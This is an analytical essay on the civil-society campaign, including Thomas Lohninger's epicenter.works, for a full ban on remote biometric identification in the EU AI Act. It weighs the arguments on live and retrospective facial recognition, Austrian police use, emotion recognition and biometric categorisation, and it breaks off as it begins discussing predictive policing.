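# Thomas Lohninger's case for a full ban on remote biometric identification in the EU AI Act

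## Who is Thomas Lohninger, and what did the Commission propose in April 2021?

Thomas Lohninger heads epicenter.works, a digital-rights association in Vienna that campaigns and goes to court against state surveillance. From 2021 his organisation and its allies in other European countries pressed the European Union to ban all remote biometric identification in the AI Act, its planned law on artificial intelligence. Remote biometric identification means finding out who someone is, usually from a distance and without their taking part, by comparing their face, gait or other bodily data with a reference database. The European Commission, the body that drafts EU laws, published its proposal for the Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal banned such identification only when police used it on live footage in public places, and it allowed exceptions.

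Lohninger came to the subject through internet regulation. He had been a programmer and an anthropologist, and net politics was his hobby until he became a policy adviser to European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of civil-society organisations. There he worked on the EU's net neutrality law, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic alike. TU Wien DIGHUM's *Thomas Lohninger*, a university profile, dates his work at epicenter.works from 2010 and his post as managing director from 2014. He joined EDRi's board in 2019 and, according to Tech Policy Press' *Thomas Lohninger*, became its vice president in 2020. When the Commission published its proposal, he was therefore running epicenter.works, a national member of EDRi, and held office in EDRi itself, which coordinated much of the European campaign, though this does not mean he wrote EDRi's papers.

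His association began as a protest against the EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006. The directive obliged telephone and internet providers to store the connection data of almost all communications for between six months and two years, even for customers not suspected of anything. The group first appeared in December 2009 as AKVorrat (short for "working group on data retention"), in a University of Vienna lecture hall that students had occupied. Its own timeline lists 106,067 signatures on a citizens' initiative and a constitutional complaint, filed in June 2012, that combined 11,139 individual ones. In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the whole directive in a joint ruling on the Austrian case and an Irish one. AKVorrat renamed itself epicenter.works in December 2016, and EDRi's *Member in the Spotlight* (2017) says it joined the network that same year.

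The directive was meant for serious crime but left each state to define the term. According to epicenter.works' *Data retention*, Austria set the threshold at offences carrying more than a year's imprisonment, and investigators then used the data almost daily, mostly for things like theft and stalking. After that experience, epicenter.works was unlikely to be reassured by exceptions for serious crime in the later dispute.

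No personal statement by Lohninger on facial recognition from around April 2021 has turned up in the Austrian outlets Der Standard, ORF or futurezone, though he may well have made some. The only one that has turned up is a paraphrase from much later. In the daily Kurier of 13 December 2024, in an article beside Trautmann's *Mehr Sicherheit mit KI-Gesichtserkennung?*, the journalist Stephanie Angerer reported that Lohninger saw the Austrian police's face-matching software as a massive interference with fundamental rights and thought such an algorithm could encourage discrimination. He does not call for a full ban in either remark. The detailed case for one comes from epicenter.works and the coalitions it joined.

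### One face against many

A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it performs verification, or one-to-one matching. The software compares the face with one stored record and returns yes or no. An airport gate that checks a traveller against a passport photograph does the same. Identification is one-to-many matching, in which the software compares an unknown face with every face in a database and returns those that resemble it most. *Der Einsatz von Gesichtserkennungstechnologien ist menschenrechtlich gefährlich*, a paper that Amnesty International's Austrian section wrote soon after the Commission's proposal, treats verification as less troubling and objects to identification.

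A match is only a similarity score above some threshold, so some matches will be wrong, and scanning a crowd creates more chances for error. In a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018, the software recognised 80 per cent of the people it was looking for and raised a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of comparisons. Trautmann calculates that with 179,000 travellers a day, that false alarm rate would have meant 179 groundless police checks daily.

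The Commission also distinguished between real-time and "post", or retrospective, identification. In real-time identification, the camera captures a face and the software compares and identifies it without significant delay. The Commission counted short delays as real time so that nobody could evade the rule by adding a pause, but it didn't specify how many minutes or hours counted as short. Anything slower was post identification. For example, police might take a recording from a surveillance camera or a bystander's phone and run the faces through a database days or years later.

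### What Article 5(1)(d) covered

Article 5 of the European Commission's *Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), to give the proposal its German title, listed the practices that the Commission wanted to prohibit. Point (d) of the first paragraph dealt with remote biometric identification. It applied only where four conditions held at once:

- Someone was using the system. Developing or selling it remained lawful.
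- The identification happened in real time.
- It happened in a publicly accessible space, meaning a physical place open to the public, whoever owned it. A shop or a railway station counted, and the internet did not.
- The purpose was law enforcement, by the police or by another body to which the state had given police powers.

The proposal would still have let the police use the technology where it was strictly necessary for one of three aims. The first was to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children. The second was to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack. The third was to find, identify or prosecute a perpetrator or suspect of any offence on the European arrest warrant list that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned. That list has 32 categories,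 ranging from terrorism and murder to fraud and forgery.

Even when an exception applied, the police had to weigh the harm that would follow without the system against the consequences for the rights of everyone it scanned, and to respect limits on time, area and persons. Each use also needed prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, which could grant it only on objective evidence that the use was necessary and proportionate. In an urgent case, the police could start first and request authorisation during or after the use. No exception took effect until a member state wrote it into national law, so one country's police could have faced a complete ban on live identification while a neighbouring country adopted all three exceptions. Campaigners objected both to the exceptions and to the narrow scope of the ban itself.

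The Commission classed all remote biometric identification outside those four conditions as high-risk. Such systems stayed legal under the Act, but the provider had to document the system, manage its risks, design it for human oversight and enter it in an EU register. They would have included a police force's system for searching recorded footage and a supermarket's system for scanning its customers live. An additional rule, specific to identification, required two people to confirm a match before anyone acted on it.

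EDRi complained in its first reaction, *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* (2021), that the Commission had banned nothing for private companies or for government authorities outside law enforcement. That is a correct reading of the proposal, but existing law also limited what a supermarket, for example, could do. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gave biometric data special protection, and the Commission left that regulation in force.

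Three neighbouring technologies also escaped the ban, and the Commission treated them more lightly still:

- Emotion recognition, software that infers feelings or intentions from biometric data such as facial expression or voice, carried only a duty to inform the people exposed to it. It became high-risk when police or migration authorities used it to detect someone's emotional state.
- Biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups such as ethnicity or sexual orientation from their biometric data, carried the same duty to inform, and the duty fell away where the law allowed the police to use the software against crime. The heading of the high-risk list mentioned categorisation, but no entry under that heading covered it.
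- Predictive policing, the use of data to forecast who will commit a crime or where crime will occur, was high-risk if the software assessed individuals or profiled people. Software that forecast only places had no clear position on the list.

### The Austrian police's software

The distinction between live and recorded footage mattered in Austria because the police there already used facial recognition on recorded footage, which the proposal permitted. The interior ministry bought the software in 2019. Schönherr's *Facial recognition technology* (2021), a law firm's article that relies on the ministry's answers to parliament, dates the pilot to between December 2019 and June 2020. In 581 cases the software helped to identify 83 unknown suspects, a little over 14 per cent. Regular use began on 1 August 2020. Cognitec, a company in Dresden, supplied the software for 448,813.20 euros, according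 to *Police in Austria use facial recognition for demonstrations* (2020). After criticism, the ministry renamed the technology "digital picture matching".

A search starts with a photograph of an unknown suspect, often a still from a surveillance camera. The software compares it with the pictures in the central police identification register and shows the investigator 30 candidates that exceed a set probability of matching. The manufacturer keeps its method of calculating that probability secret, and the ministry does not know it. In a later answer published by Parlament Österreich, the ministry insisted that the result is not an identification and only permits further enquiries.

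The register holds about 600,000 people. Suspicion of an offence is enough for the police to photograph or fingerprint someone and add them to it. A news report that Statewatch (2021) reproduced gave 638,693 entries and said they were collected in a single year under a 2020 law. That description can hardly be right, because months earlier Amnesty's paper had already put the figure at about 600,000, and the ministry relied on a much older statute. In 2020, software that could search the existing register by face came into regular use.

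The statute was section 75 of the Security Police Act of 1991, which governs the register. In August 2021, interior minister Nehammer also cited sections 110 to 115 of the Code of Criminal Procedure in *Einsatz von Gesichtserkennungssoftware* (2021). Section 75 does not mention facial recognition, but the explanatory notes to a 2016 amendment gave the ministry's reading some support by stating that the power to compare stored data included automated comparison of photographs. Amnesty International quoted that note and found it inadequate, arguing that legislators had never regulated the risks of such software. Schönherr's article also found no explicit legal basis. Years later, the data protection authority ruled that it was unlawful to use the software on a March 2023 climate protest, according to the OECD's *Austrian Police's Unlawful Use of Facial Recognition at Climate Protest* (2026).

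The police could run a search for any intentional criminal offence, however minor, and Amnesty gives theft as the most common. By 24 June 2021 they had used the software in 1,574 cases and checked 2,208 people. They had also used it after political demonstrations. In the summer of 2020 Turkish right-wing extremists attacked feminist, Kurdish and anti-fascist activists in Vienna's Favoriten district, and Der Standard reported that investigators then used facial recognition to identify the anti-fascists involved, 47 people in all. The newspaper could not establish whether they had also searched for the attackers. When asked whether the software had been used at demonstrations since that September, Nehammer said no. He said that the police did not use real-time recognition, that it had no legal basis, and that the software could not do it. He added that the police did use the software to solve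 intentional offences committed in connection with demonstrations. His denial offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to join a march, because a camera can record the crowd today and the police can search the faces next month.

The Commission's ban would not have covered any of this. The Austrian software would have been classed as high-risk, but the rules for that class might not have applied to it at first, because the Commission proposed to exempt high-risk systems already in service until someone significantly changed their design or purpose.

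### Reclaim Your Face

Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of civil-society groups centred on EDRi, was calling for a ban on biometric mass surveillance by November 2020, before the Commission published its proposal. This is the campaigners' own term for biometric monitoring of people in public places without individual suspicion. Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* lists epicenter.works among the 22 organisations that led the movement, separately from supporting partners such as Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch. It is less clear how much of the work the Viennese group did. The epicenter.works timeline has no entry on facial recognition for the first five months of 2021, when the group gave much of its attention to the EU's Covid certificate. The coalition's material did mention Austria, and EDRi's *Evidence shows a European future that is dystopian* named Austrian police among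 its examples of harmful use.

On 17 February 2021 the coalition launched a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that obliges the Commission to respond if a million people from at least seven member states sign it. The organisers asked for a law against biometric mass surveillance, including automated face recognition in public spaces. They collected 78,092 signatures, less than eight per cent of the required million and fewer than AKVorrat had gathered against data retention in Austria alone.

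The coalition credits the initiative with putting the subject on the political agenda, and there is some evidence for this. In April 2021, after a draft of the AI Act leaked and before the Commission published the final text, 62 members of the European Parliament called on the Commission to ban biometric mass surveillance as EDRi and Reclaim Your Face defined it. Whether the petition or the lobbying around it persuaded them, the coalition had allies in the Parliament before the legislative work began.

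## Why ban both live and retrospective identification, without exceptions?

*An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, a joint statement of 30 November 2021, contains the fullest demand that carries epicenter.works' name. epicenter.works drafted it with nine other organisations, and 114 groups signed it, including Amnesty International. The signatories wanted the ban in Article 5(1)(d) to apply to everyone, not only the police, to cover retrospective as well as live identification, and to have no exceptions. They also wanted to stop companies from selling systems that buyers would foreseeably use in a prohibited way.

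On 10 May 2022, 53 organisations asked members of the European Parliament for the same three changes in Article 19's *Open letter to MEPs* (2022). The Reclaim Your Face coalition, which epicenter.works helps lead, signed the letter, though neither epicenter.works nor Lohninger is listed as a signatory. The proposed ban would still allow people to unlock a phone with their face or walk through a passport gate.

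### The data protection authorities

On 18 June 2021, before either document appeared, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, adopted their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). They called for a general ban on AI that recognises human features in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context". By August EDRi had used the same wording in its *Submission to European Commission adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

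The authorities' demand overlapped with the campaign's but was not the same. As worded, the authorities' ban covered any automated recognition of faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice or keystrokes, even when it wasn't used to identify anyone, while the campaign's demand on Article 5(1)(d) concerned identification. But the campaigners wanted to ban the sale of such systems as well as their use, and the authorities wrote only about use. The Board also softened its position later. In its May 2023 guidelines it still called remote identification in public "highly undesirable", but it advised states on how to legislate for police facial recognition, as Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing* reported.

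### Scanning everyone to find one person

Seven organisations, epicenter.works not among them, set out the basic argument in EDRi's *Joint civil society recommendations for an EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). In outline it runs:

1. To find one person on a watchlist, the software has to scan every face that the camera captures.
2. Almost all of those people have given the police no reason to look for them.
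3. Scanning the bodies of unsuspected people in bulk is disproportionate, whatever the purpose.
4. So nobody should identify people this way in public.

EDRi's later guide, *Remote biometric identification* (2023), suggests calling the technique many-to-many matching, because the software scans the whole crowd even when the police are looking for one person. AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric recognition systems* adds that the police usually don't know whether that person is there.

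For live scanning, the first two premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends mainly on the third. A defender of the technology can answer that comparing a passer-by's face and deleting the data a second later does no harm. EDRi replies by citing Italy's data protection authority, which considered such scanning mass surveillance even when the operator quickly deletes the data of people who are not on the list. EDRi's reason is that people who know they may be scanned behave differently. That may be true, but it makes this argument depend partly on the next one, about deterrence.

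For recorded footage, whether the first premise is true depends on the search. It is false when the Austrian police compare a picture of one suspect with their register, because the software does not analyse the other people in the video. It is true if the police run every face in a recording of a demonstration through the database, which EDRi expressly counts as remote identification. The argument is therefore good against searches of everyone in a recording but weak against searches for one suspect.

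### Deterring lawful protest

In *Privatsphäre verteidigen* (2024), a paper urging Austria not to legalise live identification, epicenter.works argues that the technology does harm before it has matched anyone, even if the police have good intentions. People who expect the police to be able to name them at a demonstration will sometimes stay at home, even if they have done nothing wrong, and so give up exercising a fundamental right. The argument relies on a ruling by the Austrian Constitutional Court, G 72-74/2019.

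The court (Verfassungsgerichtshof, 2019) used the phrase "feeling of surveillance" about a power that let the police record vehicles and drivers with hidden cameras anywhere on the roads. According to epicenter.works, the court found that police access to section-control data created this feeling and that it could impair freedom of assembly, but that access was a different power in the same case. Section control measures a car's average speed between two cameras. The court found police access to its images a serious intrusion too, although it remarked that drivers can see the equipment and that the stretch of road is limited.

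The mistake weakens epicenter.works' argument less than it may seem, because hidden cameras are the closer parallel. The court noted that the statute's term for the equipment included facial recognition devices. It reasoned that the cameras would record almost exclusively people who had given no cause to be recorded, and that the data would show who travelled with whom and who attended an assembly. Large parts of the population could then feel watched.

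The rest of the ruling is a problem for the campaign. The court annulled the power because the police could use it against even the most minor intentional property crimes, and because no judge controlled access to the stored data. According to the headnotes on gesetzefinden.at (2019), storing data on unsuspected people can be lawful against serious crime if the conditions are strict enough. That is nearer to the Commission's model than to an unconditional ban. The deterrent effect is plausible, but its size is unknown. The court spoke of a feeling that *can* arise, and in announcing the ruling it did not estimate how many people that feeling would deter.

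### Searching the past

The Commission left retrospective identification out of its ban. Campaigners object that recordings persist, that software can search all of them for a single face, and that the combined results show where someone went and whom they met. If so, delaying the search does not make it less intrusive. For example, EDRi says an authority could reconstruct the movements, over weeks, months or years, of a journalist meeting a source or someone visiting a clinic or an LGBTQI+ venue. The EDPB and EDPS add that a mass identification system can identify thousands of people in a few hours, so a short delay hardly protects anyone. They expected retrospective identification after a political protest to have a significant chilling effect. The Constitutional Court's reasoning about vehicle data also applies here, because the court found it decisive that someone could link the data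 to reveal a person's movements and preferences.

EDRi overstates its case when it sees no salient difference, in human rights terms, between live and retrospective identification. A live match can bring police to a person within minutes. For this reason, Gikay (2022), a lecturer in AI and law at Brunel who opposes a full ban, expects live systems to cause more serious harm, such as missed flights, false arrests and distressing interrogations. With a recording, investigators have time to check the match before they act, but they do not always use it. Gikay's own example of a wrongful arrest is a Black American who spent eleven days in a New Jersey jail after a retrospective system misidentified him.

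Live and retrospective identification seem to cause different harms. Live identification exposes people to immediate police action, and retrospective identification exposes more of their past. This is enough to reject delay as a reason for lighter rules, but not to condemn every search of a recording. Lawmakers could also reduce the harm by making camera owners delete footage sooner.

### Equipment that outlives its purpose

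A narrow exception brings much of the risk of a broad one, because the police need suitable cameras, software and a database of faces before they can use it. They can't install a city-wide recognition system in the hour after a child disappears. Once they have the system, using it for a new purpose requires little more than a change in the law.

Xabier Lareo of the European Data Protection Supervisor's office said at an industry workshop that use could spread from exceptions for missing children and imminent attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed*. EDRi compared any exception to a hole in a bucket. epicenter.works wrote in *Big Brother is watching* that the exceptions "open the door to far-reaching intrusion". German campaigners made the same complaint about the final law in Humanistische Union's *Offener Brief* (2024).

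This slippery-slope argument is a prediction, but Austria has loosened limits on surveillance before, and the 2019 case contains two examples. The police used to have to delete vehicle data as soon as they had compared them with the wanted list, but a 2018 amendment let them keep all the data for up to two weeks. The same reform gave them images from average-speed cameras, although the Constitutional Court had insisted in 2007 that those images be used only for speed enforcement. In Germany, Trautmann reports, interior minister Nancy Faeser wanted to let the police compare faces with any publicly visible photograph on the internet, not just with their own records.

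A defender of exceptions can point out that the court annulled both Austrian extensions, so courts do sometimes stop this kind of growth. Gikay also argues that the exceptions would add little equipment, because Germany already had an estimated 5.2 million surveillance cameras in 2021 and London alone had more than 691,000. That is a fair point about cameras, but a camera needs recognition software to identify people, and adding that software costs less where more cameras are already installed.

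The EDPB and EDPS make a version of the argument that doesn't depend on predicting future laws. The Commission's third exception covered suspects of listed offences that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The two bodies think there will almost always be enough such suspects to justify running the system continuously. A large city probably has at least one on any given day. If judges accepted that reasoning, the exception would become the norm. This seems to be the best argument against the third exception. It is much weaker against the first, because the police do not search for an abducted child every day.

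### Errors and discrimination

The final argument is that the software's mistakes direct police attention at innocent people. If it makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, those groups will get more of that attention.

Lohninger's concern about discrimination, which Angerer reported in *Kurier*, was about the Austrian police matching recorded images, not about live cameras. The police software shows an investigator 30 candidates, so nearly all of them are the wrong person even when it works as intended, and a great deal depends on the investigator.

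Gikay cites a 2019 study that found 10 to 100 times as many false identifications for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, and two to five times as many for women as for men. With gaps that large, software that is accurate on average could still send the police mainly after members of one group. epicenter.works also points to an Austrian who spent two months in prison in Serbia after a false match.

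For live scanning, the Südkreuz trial shows how quickly false alarms pile up. Suppose that ten wanted people are among the station's 179,000 travellers on one day. (This is an illustration, not Lohninger's calculation, and it assumes that the software compares each traveller once.) At the trial's hit rate of 80 per cent, the software finds eight of them, alongside the 179 false alarms that Trautmann calculated. The share of alarms that are right is

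8 / (8 + 179) ≈ 4.3 per cent,

or about one in 23. Finding all ten would raise the share only to 5.3 per cent. The false alarms dominate because almost everyone who passes the camera is not wanted.

The trial ended in 2018, and newer software may well do better. Zulehner (2024), in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a student paper, reports that leading companies claim accuracy close to 100 per cent. Such a figure means little by itself, since a system that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99 per cent of the travellers in this example. What matters is the false alarm rate. With the same ten wanted people and the same hit rate, the result changes as follows:

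| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (Südkreuz) | 179 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 82% |

In the last row of the table, errors are only a weak argument against live scanning. A campaign that relied on that argument alone would have to drop its opposition once the software became accurate enough.

Even if the software made no errors, the police would still scan everyone to find one person. They could still reconstruct someone's movements, and the equipment would still be available for new purposes. People would probably be more deterred from marching, because they could no longer hope that the software would miss them. Discrimination would not end entirely either, since the police could use the system mostly in certain neighbourhoods. Lareo made a related point at the workshop that Biometric Update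 covered, where he said that necessity and proportionality come before accuracy.

### The case for narrow exceptions

Gikay thinks the call for a categorical ban is unsound. European law lets a state restrict most fundamental rights for a specific and legitimate purpose if the authority proves that the restriction is necessary and proportionate, and an independent body agrees. The Commission's proposal followed that pattern, and Gikay sees no reason to treat facial recognition as the one intrusion that no purpose can justify.

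The missing child is the hardest case for the campaign. If someone abducted a child an hour ago and the police have a photograph, a scan using cameras at nearby stations might find the child before the next train leaves. The other travellers would briefly lose their anonymity, and the police could delete their data at once. Lareo answered that possible gains do not establish necessity, and he compared the technology with research on human embryos, which some consider undesirable whatever its benefits. Someone who accepts trade-offs will not find that persuasive. A more practical reply is that the search requires a network that is ready for use every day of the year. How to weigh the benefit of such searches against that permanent network depends partly on how many children they would find, and neither Gikay nor EDRi offers a number.

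Imminent attacks raise a similar problem. Zulehner recalls that a surveillance camera at the airport in Portland, Maine, photographed two of the 11 September 2001 attackers, and that people later asked whether facial recognition could have prevented the attack. It could have helped only if the two men's pictures had been on a watchlist and someone had acted on the alarm. Live recognition is no use against attackers unknown to the police, but it might save many lives when the police do know the attacker. Lareo's observation that Europe has relatively little crime is a weak response to that possibility.

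According to Angerer, Austrian police used their facial recognition software to solve the December 2011 robbery of a Viennese jeweller. The robbers had disguised themselves as women, but the police identified one of them from surveillance images. The campaign's ban would apparently forbid such a search, since a shop is publicly accessible. Campaigners can reply that the police also used the software after demonstrations. VOL.AT's *Data Protection Advocates Criticize Use of Facial Recognition at Climate Demonstration* describes how police used it to identify activists who had refused to give their names in Vienna in March 2023. But this reply supports limiting the software to serious crimes at least as well as it supports a ban. The campaign's case is weakest against searches for a single suspect after a serious crime.

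Gikay also finds it inconsistent to tolerate technology companies' surveillance for advertising while forbidding the police a limited use of biometric identification in the public interest. This objection doesn't apply to the campaigners, who wanted to bind companies as well, and it overlooks that the police, unlike advertisers, can arrest people.

Gikay argues that judicial approval would limit the police, because a court would examine each request. Daniela Birnbauer, a lawyer at Schönherr, was less confident when Trautmann asked her about German plans for live recognition. She said judges would have to weigh each case by rather unclear criteria, and might in practice consider it superficially and give stock reasons. In another part of its 2019 ruling, on police spyware, Austria's Constitutional Court held that a judge's permission at the start was not sufficient and that a court or an equally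 independent body had to supervise the surveillance while it went on. That part of the ruling dealt with continuous, secret access to a person's computer, so it applies to facial recognition only by analogy. Lawmakers could also meet the court's objection by writing stronger supervision into the exceptions.

However, better supervision would not answer the first argument. A judge can limit a telephone tap to a named person's line, but even if a judge limits a live search to one suspect, at one station, during set hours, the cameras will still scan everyone who walks past.

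## What did the campaign want for emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and predictive policing?

The joint statement of November 2021, which epicenter.works helped draft, also called for bans on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and predictive policing. These practices can harm people even when nobody learns their names. The Commission had proposed little more than a duty to inform people about emotion recognition and categorisation, and it had classed most predictive policing as high-risk.

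Statewatch, one of the signatories, published the full text. The signatories wanted to prohibit:

- emotion recognition, whether the software infers feelings and mental states from biometric data or from any other data about a person's body or behaviour;
- biometric categorisation that tracks, sorts or judges people in publicly accessible spaces, and categorisation anywhere by protected characteristics, gender identity or the especially sensitive kinds of personal data, such as religion or health;
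- "AI physiognomy", meaning systems that use data about the body to draw conclusions about personality, character, or political and religious beliefs;
- AI with which police and criminal justice authorities make predictions, profiles or risk assessments in order to predict crimes.

The first item's mention of other data closes a gap in the Commission's definition of biometric data, which covered only data that allow or confirm someone's unique identification. Access Now, which also helped draft the statement, points out in its *Submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that heart rate, gait and skin conductance can't always do that. The maker of a stress detector that reads only the pulse could therefore have argued that the rules on emotion recognition did not apply.

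The signatories also wanted to ban AI that profiles migrants in ways that restrict the right to seek asylum or make the procedure unfair. They asked to widen three bans already in the proposal. The ban on social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour, would cover companies as well as public authorities. The ban on manipulative systems would no longer require proof of physical or psychological harm, and the ban on exploiting vulnerable people would protect other groups besides the young, the old and the disabled.

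The proposal let the Commission add systems to the high-risk list within eight fixed areas, but it had no such procedure for adding bans. The signatories wanted one, with written criteria for an unacceptable risk. EDRi's submission of August 2021, which credits epicenter.works as a contributor, suggested criteria such as the imbalance of power where a system is used and whether the people affected can contest it. EDRi didn't want the Commission to decide alone and preferred a more independent and representative European AI Board. Such a procedure could help bans keep up with new technology, but it might also let a board outlaw a product without a vote in Parliament.

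It is hard to tell how much epicenter.works cared about these three practices. No statement by Lohninger on any of them has turned up, though the Austrian press may have printed one. The paper that epicenter.works published in December 2024 argues only about live identification. Fair Trials' *AI Act* lists 52 signatories to a March 2022 statement against predictive policing, including EDRi but not epicenter.works. But epicenter.works' *An die EU-Gesetzgeber:innen*, a joint statement on police technology that the organisation signed, repeated all three demands and added a call for a ban on automated behaviour detection in public. The English version, Amnesty International's *Regulate police technology*, is dated 19 September 2023. Most of the detailed arguments for the three demands come from EDRi, Access Now and Fair Trials.

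### Emotion recognition

An emotion recognition system starts with a recording of a face, a voice or a bodily signal such as the pulse. Software measures features of the recording, such as the position of the mouth or the pitch of the voice, and compares them with patterns learned from labelled examples. According to BvD's *Don't be so emotional*, an article from the German association of data protection officers, the output is usually a prediction of someone's mood, general attitude or specific emotion. ÖAW-ITA's *Emotionserkennung als Hoffnungsgebiet für KI?* (2024), a briefing for the Austrian parliament, mentions uses in therapy and by security authorities at borders and in public places.

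One objection to emotion recognition is that expressions do not reliably reveal feelings. People smile out of politeness and frown when they concentrate, and a label in the training data may record only what an onlooker thought a face expressed. *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), by the American privacy organisation EPIC, criticises the assumptions that facial expressions reflect feelings and are universal. Disabled people face an additional risk because software may misread an unusual movement, voice or expression. Access Now's *Prohibit biometric categorisation in publicly accessible spaces, and any discriminatory biometric categorisation* (2023) makes that point about categorisation, but it also applies to emotion recognition.

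The same paper quotes a trade association, the International Biometrics + Identity Association, as saying that one cannot infer emotion from a mathematical template of the face. That is a striking admission from the industry, but it applies only to templates, which in face recognition are supposed to stay much the same whether a person is laughing or crying. It does not settle whether other software can infer anything about emotion from a moving face or a trembling voice.

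EDRi goes further and writes of the "complete scientific invalidity" of emotion recognition. It cites iBorderCtrl, a much-criticised EU-funded border project, and a report by its member ARTICLE 19 on the Chinese market, but gives no error rates. The campaign did not need such a sweeping claim, because a system might guess emotions somewhat better than chance and still be far too unreliable for deciding who crosses a border or keeps a job.

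The other objection applies even if the software is always right. EDRi argues that emotion recognition intrudes on freedom of thought by pressuring people to change how they express themselves and even how they think. Its example is an employee who faces disciplinary action for not showing the "right" emotions at work. A perfect detector would make this employee worse off, because they could no longer hide boredom or anger. This seems to be the better argument for a ban, since more accurate software would not weaken it. It is most convincing when the observer has power over the person observed, as an employer or a border guard does, and much less convincing when a patient has asked for the analysis.

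The Commission's proposed duty to inform people does little to answer either objection. Telling people about a system does not correct its wrong inferences, and an employee who knows about the camera still has to work in front of it. Human oversight is also weaker here than for identification, because an officer can check a face match against an identity document, but no document records what someone felt.

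### Medical uses and tired drivers

The November statement made no exception for medical uses. Euronews (2024) gives the case for one, citing European work on social robots for children with autism and on eye-tracking that helps people with reading impairments. Such products may need emotion recognition or similar data to work. The European Disability Forum (2021), which helped draft the joint statement, also wrote that AI-based assistive technology can support independent living, but warned of discrimination and breaches of privacy.

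By May 2022 part of the coalition had accepted the point. EDRi's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a list of proposed amendments, describes a comprehensive ban on emotion recognition with a limited exemption for legitimate assistive technology for disabled people. EDRi, Access Now and the European Disability Forum led the drafting. In September 2023 epicenter.works signed a statement that again demanded a ban. It didn't mention the exemption, but it linked to the amendment paper on emotion recognition.

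It is harder to tell whether the proposed bans would cover driver fatigue detection. Tiredness isn't an emotion in the ordinary sense, but the November statement refers to "mental states", which might include drowsiness. EDRi's August wording is even broader, because it would ban using people's features or behaviour to predict their future actions, and falling asleep at the wheel is arguably one of them. The campaigners probably didn't mean to forbid a camera that watches a driver's eyelids and sounds an alarm, which could prevent a crash. They could have excluded such alarms by exempting physical states such as fatigue, or by allowing warnings that go only to the driver.

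Companies can also use a safety exception to get around the ban. After the final Act allowed limited exceptions, rights groups including EDRi and Access Now warned that companies would pass off emotion recognition as health and safety tools, according to Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation*. The same camera in a lorry could set off an alarm to wake a tired driver or send the employer a daily report on the driver's temper. That risk is a good reason to restrict what the camera records and who receives the data, but not to give up the alarm.

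At the other extreme, *EU poised to crack down on AI 'emotion recognition' capability, fearing abuse* (2023), an opinion article republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, called a crackdown a mistake and most of the criticism misguided because critics ignore the potential benefits. Benefits to patients and drivers justify exceptions for them, but not letting employers monitor their staff's moods.

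### Biometric categorisation

A categorisation system takes an image or another measurement of the body and assigns the person to a group. A shop may then choose which advertisement to show, or a police officer may decide whom to stop. Access Now's 2023 paper names three suppliers:

- Herta Security in Spain, which it says offers gender and racial profiling with its facial recognition;
- VisionLabs in the Netherlands, which it says sorts consumers by appearance in order to influence what they buy;
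- Cogniware in the Czech Republic, which it says gives police software that judges people by their clothes.

The Commission's definition listed hair and eye colour alongside ethnic origin and sexual or political orientation. Access Now objected in 2021 that these are different kinds of claim. Software can read hair colour from a photograph more or less directly but can only guess at someone's politics. EDRi made the same distinction and traced such guessing to physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from the face.

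Sorting people by hair colour is harmless in a photo album, but campaigners argue that in a public square it can become a substitute for sorting by ethnicity. EDRi's examples are combining eye and hair colour to predict ethnicity, and treating a headscarf as a sign of religion. The joint statement therefore proposed banning all categorisation in public places, and only categorisation by sensitive traits elsewhere.

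Access Now attributes the claim that software can infer such traits largely to the psychologist Michal Kosinski. One of his papers reports that neural networks detect sexual orientation from facial images more accurately than humans do, and another says that facial recognition can expose political orientation. Access Now calls the research flawed and links to several critiques. It does not give the papers' accuracy figures or explain what went wrong in the experiments, so its submission alone can't show that the results are false.

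Access Now says its main objection does not depend on that. It argues that reading political opinions from a face treats them as fixed by biology and so denies people's capacity to form their own: "I can change my political views, but I cannot change my face." This doesn't quite follow, because software could guess politics somewhat better than chance from differences in hairstyles and glasses between groups, without anyone's face determining their vote. A more persuasive objection is that others could misuse a correct answer. A hostile government could do far more harm with software that reliably picked out gay people in a crowd than with software that guessed at random. The EDPB and EDPS had also recommended banning systems that sort people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation.

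Disclosure does little to prevent the harm from biometric categorisation, as with emotion recognition. EDRi mentions a system misgendering a trans person in public, and advertisements being shown to people or withheld from them based on their predicted ethnicity. More accurate software would prevent some misgendering, but it would make ethnic targeting more effective.

The proposed wording was nevertheless very broad. EDRi's list of protected grounds, taken from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, includes age and language as well as ethnicity. A ban on sorting people by protected characteristics could therefore stop a cigarette machine from estimating a customer's age from a camera image. It might even stop researchers from using software to sort test photographs by sex when they check whether a face recognition system makes more mistakes with women. The customer could show an identity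 card instead, and the researchers could ask the people in the photographs their sex. But the joint statement does not discuss such uses, and an exemption like the one for assistive technology would have made this demand easier to defend.

### Predictive policing

Some police software forecasts what a particular person will do. It compares details such as earlier arrests with other people's records and produces a risk score. The March 2022 statement, reproduced in Statewatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI*, says such assessments can influence stop and search, arrest, sentencing and probation, and can lead to the denial of welfare. Other software uses the times and places of recorded offences to forecast where crime is most likely, and commanders send patrols there.

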